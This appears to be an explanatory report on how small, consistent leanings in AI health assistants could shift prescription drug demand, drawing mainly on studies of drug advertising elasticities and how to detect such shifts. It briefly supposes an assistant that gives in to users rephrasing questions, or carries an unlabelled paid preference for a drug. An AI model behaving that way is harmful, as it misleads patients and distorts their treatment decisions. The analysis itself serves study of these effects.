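# How small leanings in an AI assistant could shift demand for drugs, and how the shift could be detected

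## How an assistant's answer can end in a prescription

People ask general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about symptoms, test results and medicines, often shortly before or after seeing a doctor. The assistants do not write prescriptions, so they influence drug use mostly by changing what patients want and then ask their doctors for. If their answers slightly favour a drug across millions of conversations, its sales could rise even if every answer is accurate. Answers that slightly discourage a drug could lower its sales in the same way. The closest evidence on how large such a shift might be comes from similar cases, including drug advertising, patients who ask their doctors for a drug by name, and software that prompted doctors to prescribe.

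### What a leaning is

A leaning is a consistent tilt in an assistant's answers toward or away from a treatment, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a 55-year-old man with slightly raised cholesterol might ask what he should do. One accurate answer opens with statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, and mentions diet further down. Another opens with diet and exercise and dwells on the muscle pain that some statin users report. A doctor could defend either. If the assistant gives the first kind of answer to 60% of such questions, and a panel of doctors would give it to 50%, the assistant has a leaning of ten percentage points toward statins. Nobody could detect this leaning from one answer, because it is a difference in how often the assistant gives each kind.

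The example makes a large assumption, that the panel's 50% is the right baseline. Doctors prescribe too many antibiotics for colds and too few statins for people at high risk of a heart attack, so an assistant that departs from their habits may be correcting them. Even without an agreed baseline, researchers can compare two assistants or track drift, which is a change in one assistant's leaning over time. These comparisons don't show whether a leaning helps patients, and that will differ from drug to drug.

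Factual errors are easier to catch than leanings. In *Invisible prescribers*, Van Kolfschooten and Gross describe how Microsoft's Copilot listed the signs of a heart attack in women but left out cold sweats and sudden shortness of breath. Any doctor who reads that answer can spot the omission and report it. A labelled advertisement is easier still to catch, because readers know a company paid for it and can discount it, and regulators know whom to hold responsible. An unlabelled preference for a drug within the answer would still count as a leaning if a company had paid for it.

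### From the answer to the pharmacy

For an ordinary prescription drug, the patient consults the assistant, comes away preferring some treatment, raises it with a doctor, receives a prescription and fills it at a pharmacy. Some people drop out at every step. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients facing a decision about a drug consult an assistant, and its leaning changes what 20 of them want. Half of those 20 mention the drug to a doctor, doctors agree to prescribe it in half of those cases, and four in five of the patients who get a prescription fill it. That makes four extra filled prescriptions per 1,000 patients. The estimate depends heavily on how doctors respond to such requests, since it would be zero if they always refused.

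Surveys suggest that many people use assistants around the time of a visit. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults from late 2025. Among recent users, 59% gave research before seeing a doctor as one reason for using AI, and 46% said the tool had made them more confident in talking to a provider or asking questions. That confidence may help turn a preference into a request, although a more confident patient may simply ask better questions.

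An assistant can also influence a patient's decision after a doctor's visit. In the same survey, 56% of recent users gave research after a visit as a reason, and 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines. Some of them were presumably deciding whether to fill a prescription or keep taking a drug. Rossillo's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* describes a patient of Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia University, who developed symptoms of low sodium and gave ChatGPT a list of her medicines. It recommended stopping one that could have this side effect. She stopped it and told Han only afterwards; by her next visit her sodium had stabilised. One anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that patients can stop a prescription drug without the doctor's approval they needed to start it. Leanings away from drugs may therefore meet less resistance than leanings toward them.

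Patients can buy over-the-counter drugs such as ibuprofen, antihistamines and many heartburn pills without seeing a doctor. Online prescribing services still involve a clinician, but less closely. Customers often arrive with a particular drug in mind and fill in a questionnaire, which a clinician who has never met them reviews. The company may then post the drug to their door. A preference formed in a chat with an assistant probably leads to a prescription more often through these services than through a visit to a family doctor who knows the patient's history.

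In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users said that information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. (West Health puts this at about 14 million Americans, but 14% of its estimated 66 million users would be about nine million.) Each skipped visit is a lost opportunity to prescribe a drug, even if the assistant's answer did not favor or discourage any particular one.

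The person asking may not be the patient, so an answer can also reach a patient who never opened the app. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports an estimate by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. The estimate counts messages, and one person can send dozens.

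### How many people ask

In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the newest worldwide figure: more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported the company's figure as 230 million in January, so the number seems to have grown by about 30% in half a year. The definitions are loose, however. The 230 million included people asking about wellness as well as health, while OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reported that one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million, asked about healthcare each week. Only some of these people are asking about anything a drug could treat, and OpenAI's own examples of health questions include building a healthier routine.

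Independent surveys cover only the United States, but their questions are more useful. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that monthly use had nearly doubled since June 2024. In an earlier poll, from late February and early March, KFF (2026) asked what people wanted to know. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about eight possible reasons for using AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the full results.

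| Survey | Fieldwork | Use of AI tools or chatbots | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | Any health information or advice, past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | Physical or mental health advice, past year | 32% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | To understand and compare treatments for physical health, past year | 19% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Health information at least monthly | 29% (17% in June 2024) |
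| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | At least one of eight health reasons, ever | 34% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Information about treatments, ever | 22% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | To help decide whether to go to a doctor, ever | 15% |

The surveys' results are fairly similar, given how much the wording of their questions differs. About a third of American adults use assistants for health in some way, and about a fifth use them to learn about treatments.

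Conversation logs are a useful check on what people report, because people may forget what they asked or prefer not to say. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 65,689 American adults agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. Of the panel, 49% had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. The panel consists of ChatGPT users who volunteered their logs, so the 49% is not an estimate for all American adults.

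Estimating demand requires the assistant's reach, meaning the share of patients facing a treatment decision who consult the assistant about it. None of these numbers measures exactly that. The surveys could overstate reach, because older people are the heaviest users of prescription drugs but not of assistants. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. A leaning in answers about acne or anxiety drugs would therefore reach a larger share of the relevant patients than a leaning in answers about heart drugs.

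The surveys could also understate how many people get health information from AI. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links. Van Kolfschooten and Gross point out that most people who read these summaries never chose to consult an AI system. Many of them would presumably tell a pollster that they don't use one.

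### Why a small leaning can matter

Doctors have leanings too, and some prescribe antidepressants more readily than others. Suppose each doctor's prescribing rate differs from the ideal by some amount, and that these biases are independent and centred on zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of s. The average bias of n doctors then has a spread of s divided by the square root of n. If s is ten percentage points and there are 10,000 doctors, the average is typically off by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the biases of eager and reluctant prescribers cancel out. An eager doctor's patients may still get drugs they do not need, but total sales barely change.

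The biases of copies of one assistant do not cancel out in this way. Every user of a given version talks to the same model, so a one-point bias in that model is still a one-point bias after ten million conversations. In this example, the assistant is a tenth as biased as a typical doctor, but it shifts the average across its users ten times as much as the doctors' independent biases do.

This contrast is overstated, because doctors' biases are not independent. Doctors attend the same medical schools, read the same guidelines and receive visits from the same sales representatives. If the correlation between any two doctors' biases is r, the spread of their average cannot fall below s times the square root of r, however many doctors there are. In the example above, a correlation of 0.04 would leave a spread of at least two percentage points, more than the assistant's one point. Doctors shared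 biases long before chatbots existed, and some of those biases were large.

Competition between assistants only partly dilutes a shared bias. If patients divided themselves evenly among three assistants with unrelated biases, the average would keep 58% of the original spread (one divided by the square root of three). The biases are probably related, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Van Kolfschooten and Gross raise a similar worry about search, where one synthetic answer now replaces a list of hospitals, public agencies, patient forums and blogs. The old list included many poor sources, but their faults differed and readers could compare them. However, uniformity also lets a developer who finds a harmful leaning correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 doctors.

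The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. For example, each mother under 30 had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but these mothers were so numerous that they had about half of all affected babies. Rose concluded that a small shift in a whole population could do more than intensive treatment of the few people at the extreme. The same reasoning applies to prescribing. A hundred reckless doctors who each put 200 patients a year on an unnecessary drug would account for 20,000 patients, while an assistant that tips one decision in a thousand among the 40 million people who consult it would account for 40,000.

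Rose was writing mainly about quantities such as blood pressure, where every small reduction lowers the risk a little. A prescription is either written or not, so a slight push changes the outcome only in borderline cases, and it may have no effect if the doctor prescribes strictly by the guideline. An assistant's leanings should therefore matter most where reasonable doctors disagree and the patient's wishes often decide, as with statins for people at moderate risk or antidepressants for mild depression. They should matter least for drugs like insulin in type 1 diabetes, where there is no real choice to influence.

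### Drug advertising as the nearest comparison

Direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA) is the advertising of prescription drugs to the public rather than to doctors. Among high-income countries, only the United States and New Zealand allow it in full, meaning a company can name both the drug and the condition it treats. The European Union bans it. In the United States it grew quickly after 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration let broadcast advertisements give the main risks and point viewers elsewhere for the full list. DTCA is the closest long-studied comparison to an assistant's influence because in both cases people who cannot prescribe for themselves have to form a preference, take it to a doctor and fill the prescription. Economists also have decades of spending and sales records from which to estimate the elasticity of sales to advertising, which is the percentage change in sales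 that follows a 1% change in advertising.

The comparison is imperfect because a television advertisement for a statin reaches millions of people who have no decision to make about statins, whereas an assistant answers someone who has just asked, perhaps in the week of an appointment. The assistant also adapts its answer to that person. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected medical records, including current medicines and laboratory results, though OpenAI says it does not use this information to target advertisements. Adapting can also mean giving people what they already want. Nina Suda, a diabetes specialist whom Rossillo interviewed, says patients may rephrase a question until they get a certain answer. An assistant that gives in would strengthen existing demand, including demand that advertising had created.

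Users also do not see the assistant as a seller, whereas they know why a drug company praises its own drug. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. West Health, which counted neutral answers separately, found that only 33% of recent users trusted it and 34% distrusted it, so the size of the assistant's advantage over a drug company is uncertain.

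Other differences suggest that an assistant's leaning would have a weaker effect than advertising. A company repeats its message for months and designs it to sell one product, while an assistant usually mentions several options and often advises seeing a doctor. Companies also do not pay for advertisements that steer patients away from their own drugs, so the research on advertising is much less informative about an assistant that leans against a drug.

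## Statin advertisements displaced by the 2008 US elections

In 2007 and 2008, drug companies ran television campaigns in the United States for four branded cholesterol drugs: Lipitor, Crestor, Vytorin and Zetia. Sinkinson and Starc (2017), in *Ask Your Doctor?*, used the surge in political advertising before the 2008 elections to estimate how much those campaigns changed sales. Lipitor and Crestor are statins. Zetia blocks the absorption of cholesterol from food, and Vytorin combines Zetia with an older statin, Zocor. Zocor's patent expired in 2006, so doctors could also prescribe a cheap generic version that nobody advertised. A viewer who went to the doctor because of a Lipitor advertisement might therefore be prescribed Lipitor, a generic, or nothing.

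### Why a plain correlation misleads

If a drug sells better where its maker advertises it more, the advertisements may not be the cause, because companies choose where to advertise. Suppose people in one city are already unusually keen on Lipitor. Pfizer, which makes it, may find that advertisements are more profitable there and buy more of them. Sales and advertising would then both be high in that city even if the advertisements had persuaded nobody.

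Rivals' responses make the problem worse. If Pfizer advertises heavily in the city, AstraZeneca, the maker of Crestor, may respond by advertising more. A researcher would then see heavy Crestor advertising alongside strong Lipitor sales, and might conclude that Crestor's advertisements help Lipitor even though they take customers from it.

These errors can push an estimate up or down. Sinkinson and Starc simulated markets in which they knew the true effects, then tried to recover them with a simple regression. In one example, the true elasticity of sales to a drug's own advertising was 0.080, but the regression gave 0.029. They found a similar gap in the real data, where a simple regression gave 0.024 and the equivalent estimate from election-driven changes in advertising was 0.147. When a study finds no effect, then, the advertisements may have done nothing, or a bias of this kind may have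 hidden their effect. *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and the Demand for Cholesterol-Reducing Drugs* (2002), for example, covered statins from 1995 to 2000 and found no statistically significant effect from any form of advertising or promotion.

### How elections moved drug advertisements

To get around the problem, researchers need a change in drug advertising that is unrelated to demand for the drug. Election campaigns cause such changes because they buy premium television slots and can displace advertisements that companies have already booked. The timing depends on the primary calendar and on which races are close, neither of which has much to do with demand for statins. In January 2008, just before and after its caucuses, Iowa had 5,120 political advertisements and 126 for statins, while the average elsewhere was 19 political and 133 for statins.

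The displacement was modest. In the median television market, the busiest month of political advertising pushed out about nine Lipitor advertisements, or 16% of the total. In a market at the 90th percentile, it pushed out 18, or 30%.

Sinkinson and Starc combined counts of drug and political advertisements with the insurance records of people covered by large employers, in 186 television markets from July 2007 to November 2008. They used an instrumental-variable method, first predicting each market's drug advertising from its political advertising and then relating sales to the predicted amount. This leaves out any extra advertising that Pfizer bought in a market because Lipitor was already popular there.

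The method depends on political advertising affecting statin sales only by displacing statin advertisements. Several checks support this assumption. Drug companies did not shift their advertisements to the months before or after, or to local radio and newspapers. Their payments to doctors did not follow the political calendar either, at least in 2014, the year for which data were available. The dip in sales of non-advertised drugs disappeared when the analysis dated the primaries a year later than they took place.

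These checks don't rule out that part of the apparent effect of statin advertising could come from advertisements for other drugs. Campaigns presumably displaced those advertisements too, and some of them would have sent viewers to a doctor who might then have tested their cholesterol.

### The halt of the Lipitor campaign

Political advertising displaced advertisements for all the statin brands at once. Lipitor's sales should fall when it loses its own advertisements and rise when Crestor loses its advertisements, so a study that relies on the elections alone can measure only the sum of the two effects.

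Pfizer's Lipitor campaign starred Robert Jarvik, the developer of an artificial heart, who was not a licensed cardiologist and had a stunt double in some of the advertisements. After critics, including members of Congress, called the campaign misleading, Pfizer withdrew it in April 2008 and had no new one ready until September. Between those months, political advertising could displace Crestor's advertisements but not Lipitor's. Lipitor's sales in that period therefore show the effect of a rival losing airtime, separate from the effect of a drug losing its own.

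Sinkinson and Starc's first, simple version of this comparison is less convincing than they suggest. Outside the halt, Lipitor's sales were about 9.5% lower in markets and months with political advertising. During the halt this gap vanished, which they take as evidence that Crestor's advertisements had been taking customers from Lipitor. If so, displacing Crestor's advertisements should have raised Lipitor's sales, but the coefficients imply almost no change (−0.0955 + 0.0979 = 0.0024). The 9.5% gap is also too large for advertising alone to explain, since a typical market lost only a sixth of its Lipitor advertisements even at the peak. The comparison does not adjust for the date, so anything else that changed during 2008 could have contributed to the gap. Their fuller regressions give better evidence because they adjust for trends in each drug's sales.

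### Three elasticities

In simplified form, the main equation is:

log(revenue) = a + b × log(1 + own advertisements) + c × log(1 + rivals' advertisements) + controls

Revenue is measured per insured person. The advertising figures are averages over the current and previous months, because patients need time to see a doctor. Since both sides of the equation are in logarithms, b and c are elasticities. A separate regression estimates the effect on unadvertised drugs in the class.

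| Who advertises 10% more | Whose revenue changes | Elasticity | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's own maker | The advertised drug | 0.0761 | +0.76% |
| Makers of rival advertised drugs | The same advertised drug | −0.0547 | −0.55% |
| All the advertised brands | Non-advertised drugs in the class | 0.0188 | +0.19% |

The negative number measures business stealing. When Crestor's maker advertises more, some patients who would have started Lipitor start Crestor instead. The 0.19% measures class spillover. For example, a Lipitor advertisement may prompt someone to ask about cholesterol, and the doctor may then prescribe generic Zocor because it is cheaper.

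Larger changes do not scale up in proportion. Under the same equation, doubling a drug's advertising raises its revenue by about 5%, not 7.6%.

If all the brands advertised 10% more at once, business stealing would cancel most of the gain, leaving each with only about 0.2% more revenue. For the class as a whole, including generics, the estimated elasticity is 0.0128, or about 0.13% more revenue. (The paper's text gives 0.16%.) Advertising therefore affected which drug people took much more than whether they took one. For an assistant that leaned toward statins in general, the class figure would be a closer comparison than the 0.76%.

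All these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a 10% increase in a drug's own advertising runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%, and the interval for the spillover runs from barely above zero to almost 0.4%.

The estimate of business stealing is also more sensitive to the choice of statistical controls than the estimate of what happens when everyone advertises more. The figures of 0.0761 and −0.0547 come from a version of the regression that gives each drug its own straight-line trend. That version still uses the halt as a source of variation, which leaves it open to an objection that the economist Ginger Jin made to an early draft in *Discussion of Sinkinson & Starc* (2014). She pointed out that the end of the Jarvik advertisements could have affected demand for all statins directly, for instance if news coverage put people off. Sinkinson and Starc responded in the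 2017 paper with a version that lets each drug's average sales differ before, during and after the halt. They prefer this version, and its elasticities are about twice as large: 0.1395 for a drug's own advertising and −0.1155 for rivals'. The net effect of a general 10% increase in advertising hardly changes, at 0.24% for each advertised brand instead of 0.21%.

The smaller figures come from the 2015 draft of Sinkinson and Starc's *Ask Your Doctor?*, whose main results were 0.0764, −0.0548 and 0.02. The abstract of the published version, in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2019), confirms the business stealing and the spillover but gives no elasticities. *Could Drug Ads Have Positive Side Effects?* (2018), a summary Sinkinson and Starc wrote for general readers on EconoFact, repeats the 0.19% spillover but not the figures for own and rival advertising. Those two figures are best treated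 as working-paper estimates.

### Mostly new patients

A repeat of the analysis used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older Americans. Across all prescriptions, the elasticity to a drug's own advertising was 0.131, close to the paper's preferred estimate for people with employer insurance. For first prescriptions it was 0.371, nearly three times as large.

People who already take a statin seldom change what they take. In the study's model of demand, about 97% of Lipitor users in one month are still taking it the next, and advertising has almost no effect on whether they continue. Advertising has its largest effects on people who were not taking a statin.

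It is less clear how many of the new Lipitor or Crestor patients were new to treatment. The Medicare analysis counts a patient's first prescription for any of the four brands, so some of these patients may have switched from a generic. The demand model tracks generic users separately, but it includes no direct effect of advertising on switches from a generic to an advertised brand. The model is not evidence that such switches were rare, because that is largely built into its assumptions.

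In the model, one extra advertisement in every market leads 40 to 45 more people across the country to start the advertised drug, while 12 to 17 fewer start its main rival. A national slot cost about $93,000, or a little over $2,000 for each new patient. At $90 a month for an average of 33 months, each patient would bring in nearly $3,000. The advertisement could therefore pay for itself even though its effect would be far too small for any doctor to notice.

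### A simulated ban

Sinkinson and Starc then used the model to estimate the effect of a government ban on all television advertising of these drugs from January 2008. Over the year, 636,500 fewer people would have started a statin, reducing the total number of patients by about 2%. New patients would have accounted for 87% of the lost revenue.

Most of the fall was in non-advertised drugs, which had more users to begin with and would have lost the spillover from the brands' advertising. Crestor's sales barely changed, because the end of Lipitor's advertisements offset the loss of its own. Lipitor lost sales in most months but gained during the halt, when the ban removed only its rivals' advertisements.

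A ban is a much bigger change than the elections caused, so the result depends heavily on the model. The average market had 98 advertisements for these drugs a month. Applying the class elasticity of 0.0128 directly to a fall from 98 to zero gives a drop in revenue of nearly 6%, well above the 2% fall in patients. Revenue and patient numbers are different measures, and patients in the model leave treatment only gradually, but the gap still shows that such a large extrapolation is uncertain.

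The simulation also assumes that companies would not change their prices or promotion to doctors. *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Dynamic Equilibrium* (Dubois and Pakes, 2026) lets promotion to doctors adjust, using data on cholesterol drugs from 2002 to 2014. In its simulation, a ban on consumer advertising leads companies to cut promotion to doctors by 9.2%, because they tend to use the two kinds of marketing together. The share of people with high cholesterol who take a branded drug falls from 19.5% to 17.2%, while the share taking a generic rises from 23.1% to 24.0%.

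In both simulations, a ban would reduce the total number of people on treatment, but the results for generics differ. This is partly because Dubois and Pakes assume that advertising makes only the advertised drug more attractive. Their model therefore excludes any spillover to other drugs in the class, so a ban can only increase demand for generics. Sinkinson and Starc estimated the spillover from data, although imprecisely, so their study is the better guide on this point.

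### Why the authors judged the advertising worthwhile

A fall in statin use does harm only if the people who miss out would have benefited. The election study valued that benefit using figures from a study of selling statins over the counter. That study put the cost of treatment, including drugs, doctor visits and side effects, at $5,667 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the equivalent of one year in perfect health. It also implied a gain of 0.22 QALYs for each person who starts a statin.

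They then added the cost of the advertising. Companies spent $135 million on it in 2008, or about $212 for each of the 636,500 extra patients. Dividing by 0.22 gives $964 per QALY, which brings the total to $6,631 per QALY. Economists commonly value a QALY at $75,000 to $100,000, so on these figures the advertising was well worth its cost. They also estimate that the 636,500 extra patients would avoid about 7,500 heart attacks.

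The conclusion holds even with fairly large errors in the costs. The authors calculate that the advertising would still be cost-effective if half of the extra patients were unsuitable for a statin. They also found that patients in markets with more and less statin advertising were broadly similar in age, sex and death rates. This is weak reassurance, because these measures don't show whether a patient had high cholesterol or a high risk of heart disease. Viewers who start a statin because of an advertisement might have less to gain than the average patient, in which case the heart-attack estimate would be too high.

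Jin urged care with this part of the work and noted that business stealing is not always wasteful, since some patients may switch to a drug that suits them better. That benefit is probably small for statins, which are close substitutes.

Sinkinson and Starc also argue that the benefits of extra statin use exceeded the cost of all consumer drug advertising in 2008. Replacing $135 million with the industry's total of $4.4 billion raises the cost to about $37,000 per QALY, still below the usual threshold. But this calculation assumes that advertising for every other drug did no harm. It is little help in judging whether advertisements for a sleeping pill or a testosterone gel were worth having.

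### How far the result carries

More demand for statins is likely to improve health, because they are effective, cause few side effects and closely resemble one another, and many people who could benefit do not take them. Statins are unusual in this respect, and the same increase in demand for a drug with smaller benefits or greater risks could make patients worse off.

The elasticities may not transfer either. They come from four brands over 17 months, when insurance covered most of the price and television was the main advertising medium. Companies also tend to advertise drugs whose demand they expect to respond to advertising, so demand for a typical drug might respond less.

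The elections caused only ordinary variation in advertising, such as nine fewer Lipitor advertisements in a month. The only complete stop was Pfizer's withdrawal of its campaign, which came with bad publicity, so its effect is hard to isolate. An update that changed what an assistant told every user about statins could be more abrupt than either.

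## The Medicare advertising surge and other tests of drug advertising

On 1 January 2006 Medicare began to cover outpatient prescription drugs through a benefit called Part D, and drug companies began advertising more heavily in places with many older residents. The effect on advertising was broader and lasted longer than that of the 2008 elections, which displaced a modest number of statin advertisements for a few months. Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023), in *Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization*, used the surge to measure how advertising affects people too young to receive the benefit. They found a much larger effect than Sinkinson and Starc did for statins.

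### How Part D changed what younger people saw

Part D cut what older people paid for their drugs, so older viewers who were interested in an advertised drug became more likely to buy it. This gave companies the most reason to advertise where older people made up a large share of the population. That share ranged from 8% in the Houston television market to 26% in Fort Myers–Naples, Florida.

Younger people in those places saw the extra advertisements too, because companies can't choose who watches their advertisements on local television. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Alpert compared West Palm Beach, Florida, which has a large older population, with Denver, which has a much younger one. After 2006, a 50-year-old in West Palm Beach would typically have seen a larger increase in drug advertising than a 50-year-old in Denver, although neither was old enough for Part D. If 50-year-olds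 in West Palm Beach then began filling more prescriptions than those in Denver, advertising is a likely reason.

Alpert and colleagues used ratings from the audience research company Nielsen to measure how many times the average person saw a drug's commercials. Their prescription data came from the 2004 to 2010 insurance claims of people aged 40 to 60 at more than 40 large employers. The main analysis covers 50 advertised drugs for depression, diabetes, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and osteoporosis.

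Before Part D, people under 65 saw almost the same number of drug advertisements whether they lived in an older or a younger area. Afterwards, those in the older half of markets saw about 25 more a year than those in the younger half, a relative rise of 6%. For the five conditions, advertising rose by 8.1% and prescriptions for the advertised drugs rose by 4.5%, starting in the first quarter of 2006. The paper's estimate of the elasticity is 0.54, which is roughly 4.5% divided by 8.1%.

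### New patients, better adherence and generics

About 70% of the increase came from people starting treatment, and the rest from patients taking their drugs more regularly. Among people already on treatment before Part D, more advertising raised the share who were highly adherent, meaning that the prescriptions they filled covered at least 80% of the days in a quarter. This may be because the commercials reminded them to take their pills.

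People who started because of the advertising seem to have taken their drugs less consistently. The paper estimates that 32% of them were highly adherent, compared with 63% of existing patients. This comparison is fragile because it depends on a half-percentage-point difference between two regression estimates, and the paper calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Prescriptions for unadvertised generics also rose, in line with the class spillover in the statin study. Unadvertised brands gained little or nothing, which suggests that doctors or insurers were steering patients toward the cheaper drugs. If an assistant leaned toward one brand, some of the extra sales would probably go to generics.

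Some people who see a doctor because of advertising leave without a drug. *Spillover Effects from Direct-to-Consumer Advertising (DTCA) of Prescription Drugs*, a conference abstract by Eisenberg, Rabideau and colleagues (2019), applied the same design to doctor visits. In areas with many older residents, 2.8 more people per 1,000 visited a doctor about one of the five conditions after Part D. In the preliminary analysis, a large share of the extra visits did not lead to a drug claim in the short term.

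### Other ways Part D could have raised prescriptions

The design fails if Part D affected younger patients other than through advertising. Drug prices could have fallen more in areas with many older residents, but Alpert and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies could also have sent more sales representatives to doctors there, or doctors who were prescribing more to older patients could have started prescribing more to everyone.

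The study had no local data on sales visits, so it tested these last two explanations indirectly. Everyone in a television market receives the same commercials, but the share of older residents varies by neighbourhood. Within the Tampa market, it ranges from 11% to 27% between postal areas. If sales representatives or doctors' habits had caused the effect, prescriptions should have risen most in the areas with the most older residents. The effect disappeared when areas within the same market were compared, as it should if television was responsible.

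Use of drug classes that no company advertised also rose slightly in the older markets, by 1.3% or 2.3% depending on the method, compared with 8.2% or 6.2% for advertised classes. If the small rise reflects other effects of Part D, and those effects were equally large for advertised drugs, they would account for 16% to 37% of the main result. That would reduce the elasticity from 0.54 to between 0.34 and 0.45.

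Even the reduced figure looks high. The regression coefficients imply that a person in a typical older market saw only about one more advertisement a year for each condition than a person in a typical younger market, and it would be surprising if that raised prescriptions by 4.5%.

### Antidepressant sales on either side of a border

*Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (Shapiro 2018) compares neighbouring counties in different television markets. In Ohio, five counties at the edge of the Cleveland market touch the Columbus market. People on either side of the border have similar weather and job prospects but see different local commercials. If Zoloft's maker bought more advertising in Columbus one month, and sales then rose on the Columbus side relative to the Cleveland side, the commercials probably caused the difference.

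The study covers 153 such borders from 1997 to 2003, with prescription records from a 5% sample of the doctors who prescribed antidepressants. It controls for permanent differences between the two sides of a border and for changes over time that affect both. In the same comparison, advertising for over-the-counter sleep aids, which should not affect antidepressant sales, had no meaningful effect on them.

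The elasticity of a brand's sales to its own advertising ranged from 0.018 to 0.037. Unlike statin brands, antidepressant brands also gained from their rivals' advertising. An additional dollar of Zoloft advertising per 100 people led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions in the same month, only about 20,000 of them for Zoloft. Shapiro suggests that viewers may remember a commercial about depression but forget the brand. Patients also often try several antidepressants before finding one that suits them, so a person who starts on Zoloft may end up on Prozac.

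The effect on the class also lasted longer than a brand's gain at its rivals' expense. About a third of the class effect faded each month, so 90% was gone after six months, while the brand's gain lost 90% within two. At average spending, the estimates imply that a 10% rise in advertising increases antidepressant use by about 0.4% in the first month. If companies kept spending at the higher level, the increase would build to about 1.2% as the monthly effects accumulated. In Shapiro's simulation of an industry cooperative that quadrupled advertising, antidepressant use grew by 18%.

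### American advertisements in Canada

Both of these studies measure the effect of changes in advertising for drugs that companies mostly advertised already. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising on use of etanercept, mometasone* (Law, Majumdar and Soumerai, 2008) examined what happened when campaigns began. Canada bans advertisements that give both a drug's name and its use, but English-speaking Canadians see many of them on American channels. Foreign programmes make up about 30% of their viewing, against less than 5% for French speakers. The study therefore compared monthly prescriptions in eight mainly English-speaking provinces with those in Quebec, before and after each campaign started in the United States.

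They found no detectable effect for etanercept, an arthritis drug, or mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. Prescriptions for tegaserod, a drug for women with irritable bowel syndrome and constipation, rose by 42% immediately after a television campaign began in August 2003. Within two years the difference between the English-speaking provinces and Quebec had vanished, although the advertising continued. Prescriptions also rose by 56% in Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, but that analysis had no comparison group.

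The type of drug may explain why the results differed. Patients had to see a specialist to get etanercept, and both etanercept and mometasone had competitors. Tegaserod was the only drug approved in Canada for its condition, so a patient who asked about the condition was likely to hear about tegaserod. The design is better at detecting large jumps than increases of one or two per cent, especially as Canadians saw only some of the advertising. The two null results are therefore compatible with the small elasticities in Shapiro's study.

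### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures advertising. Alpert and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used spending, and that each extra dollar tends to buy fewer additional views. A review of advertising across many consumer products found that elasticities based on views were on average 2.3 times as large as those based on spending. Dividing Alpert and colleagues' views-based elasticity of 0.54 by 2.3 gives 0.23, or 0.14 to 0.19 after allowing for other effects of Part D.

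This conversion does not fully reconcile the studies. *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (Shapiro 2022) again compared antidepressant prescriptions across market borders, this time using Nielsen ratings, as Alpert and colleagues did, and found an elasticity of new prescriptions of only 0.031. The gap with the statin study is also wider than Alpert and colleagues suggest. They compare their result with Sinkinson and Starc's estimates of 0.08 to 0.14 for a single drug's own advertising. But Part D raised advertising for competing brands together, so gains at a rival's expense would largely have cancelled out. The closer comparison is with the effect of all the statin brands advertising more at once, which was only about 0.02 for each brand.

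Differences in duration explain more of the gap. Elections removed statin advertisements briefly, and most people already taking a statin kept taking it. The surge after 2006 lasted for years, long enough for new patients to accumulate. In Shapiro's first study, for example, the sustained effect on antidepressant use is about three times the effect in the first month.

Dave and Saffer, in *The Impact of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising on Pharmaceutical Prices and Demand*, studied four classes of drugs from 1994 to 2005, when broadcast advertising grew from almost nothing. After adjusting for promotion to doctors, they estimated a sales elasticity of 0.10 for broadcast advertising and 0.05 for other kinds, such as print. Advertising also raised prices slightly, with elasticities of 0.04 and 0.02. They followed each drug over time but had no outside event, such as an election, that shifted its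 advertising, so the estimates could be biased in either direction.

| Study | Drugs | What the elasticity measures | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkinson and Starc | Cholesterol drugs | Revenue, from a drug's own advertising | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Sinkinson and Starc | Cholesterol drugs | Revenue of each advertised brand, and of unadvertised drugs, from all brands' advertising | 0.02 |
| Shapiro, first study | Antidepressants | A brand's sales, from its own advertising | 0.02 to 0.04 |
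| Shapiro, first study | Antidepressants | Use of the whole class, from all brands' advertising | 0.04 at first, 0.12 if sustained |
| Shapiro, second study | Antidepressants | New prescriptions in the class, from views | 0.03 |
| Dave and Saffer | Four classes | A drug's sales, from its own broadcast advertising | 0.10 |
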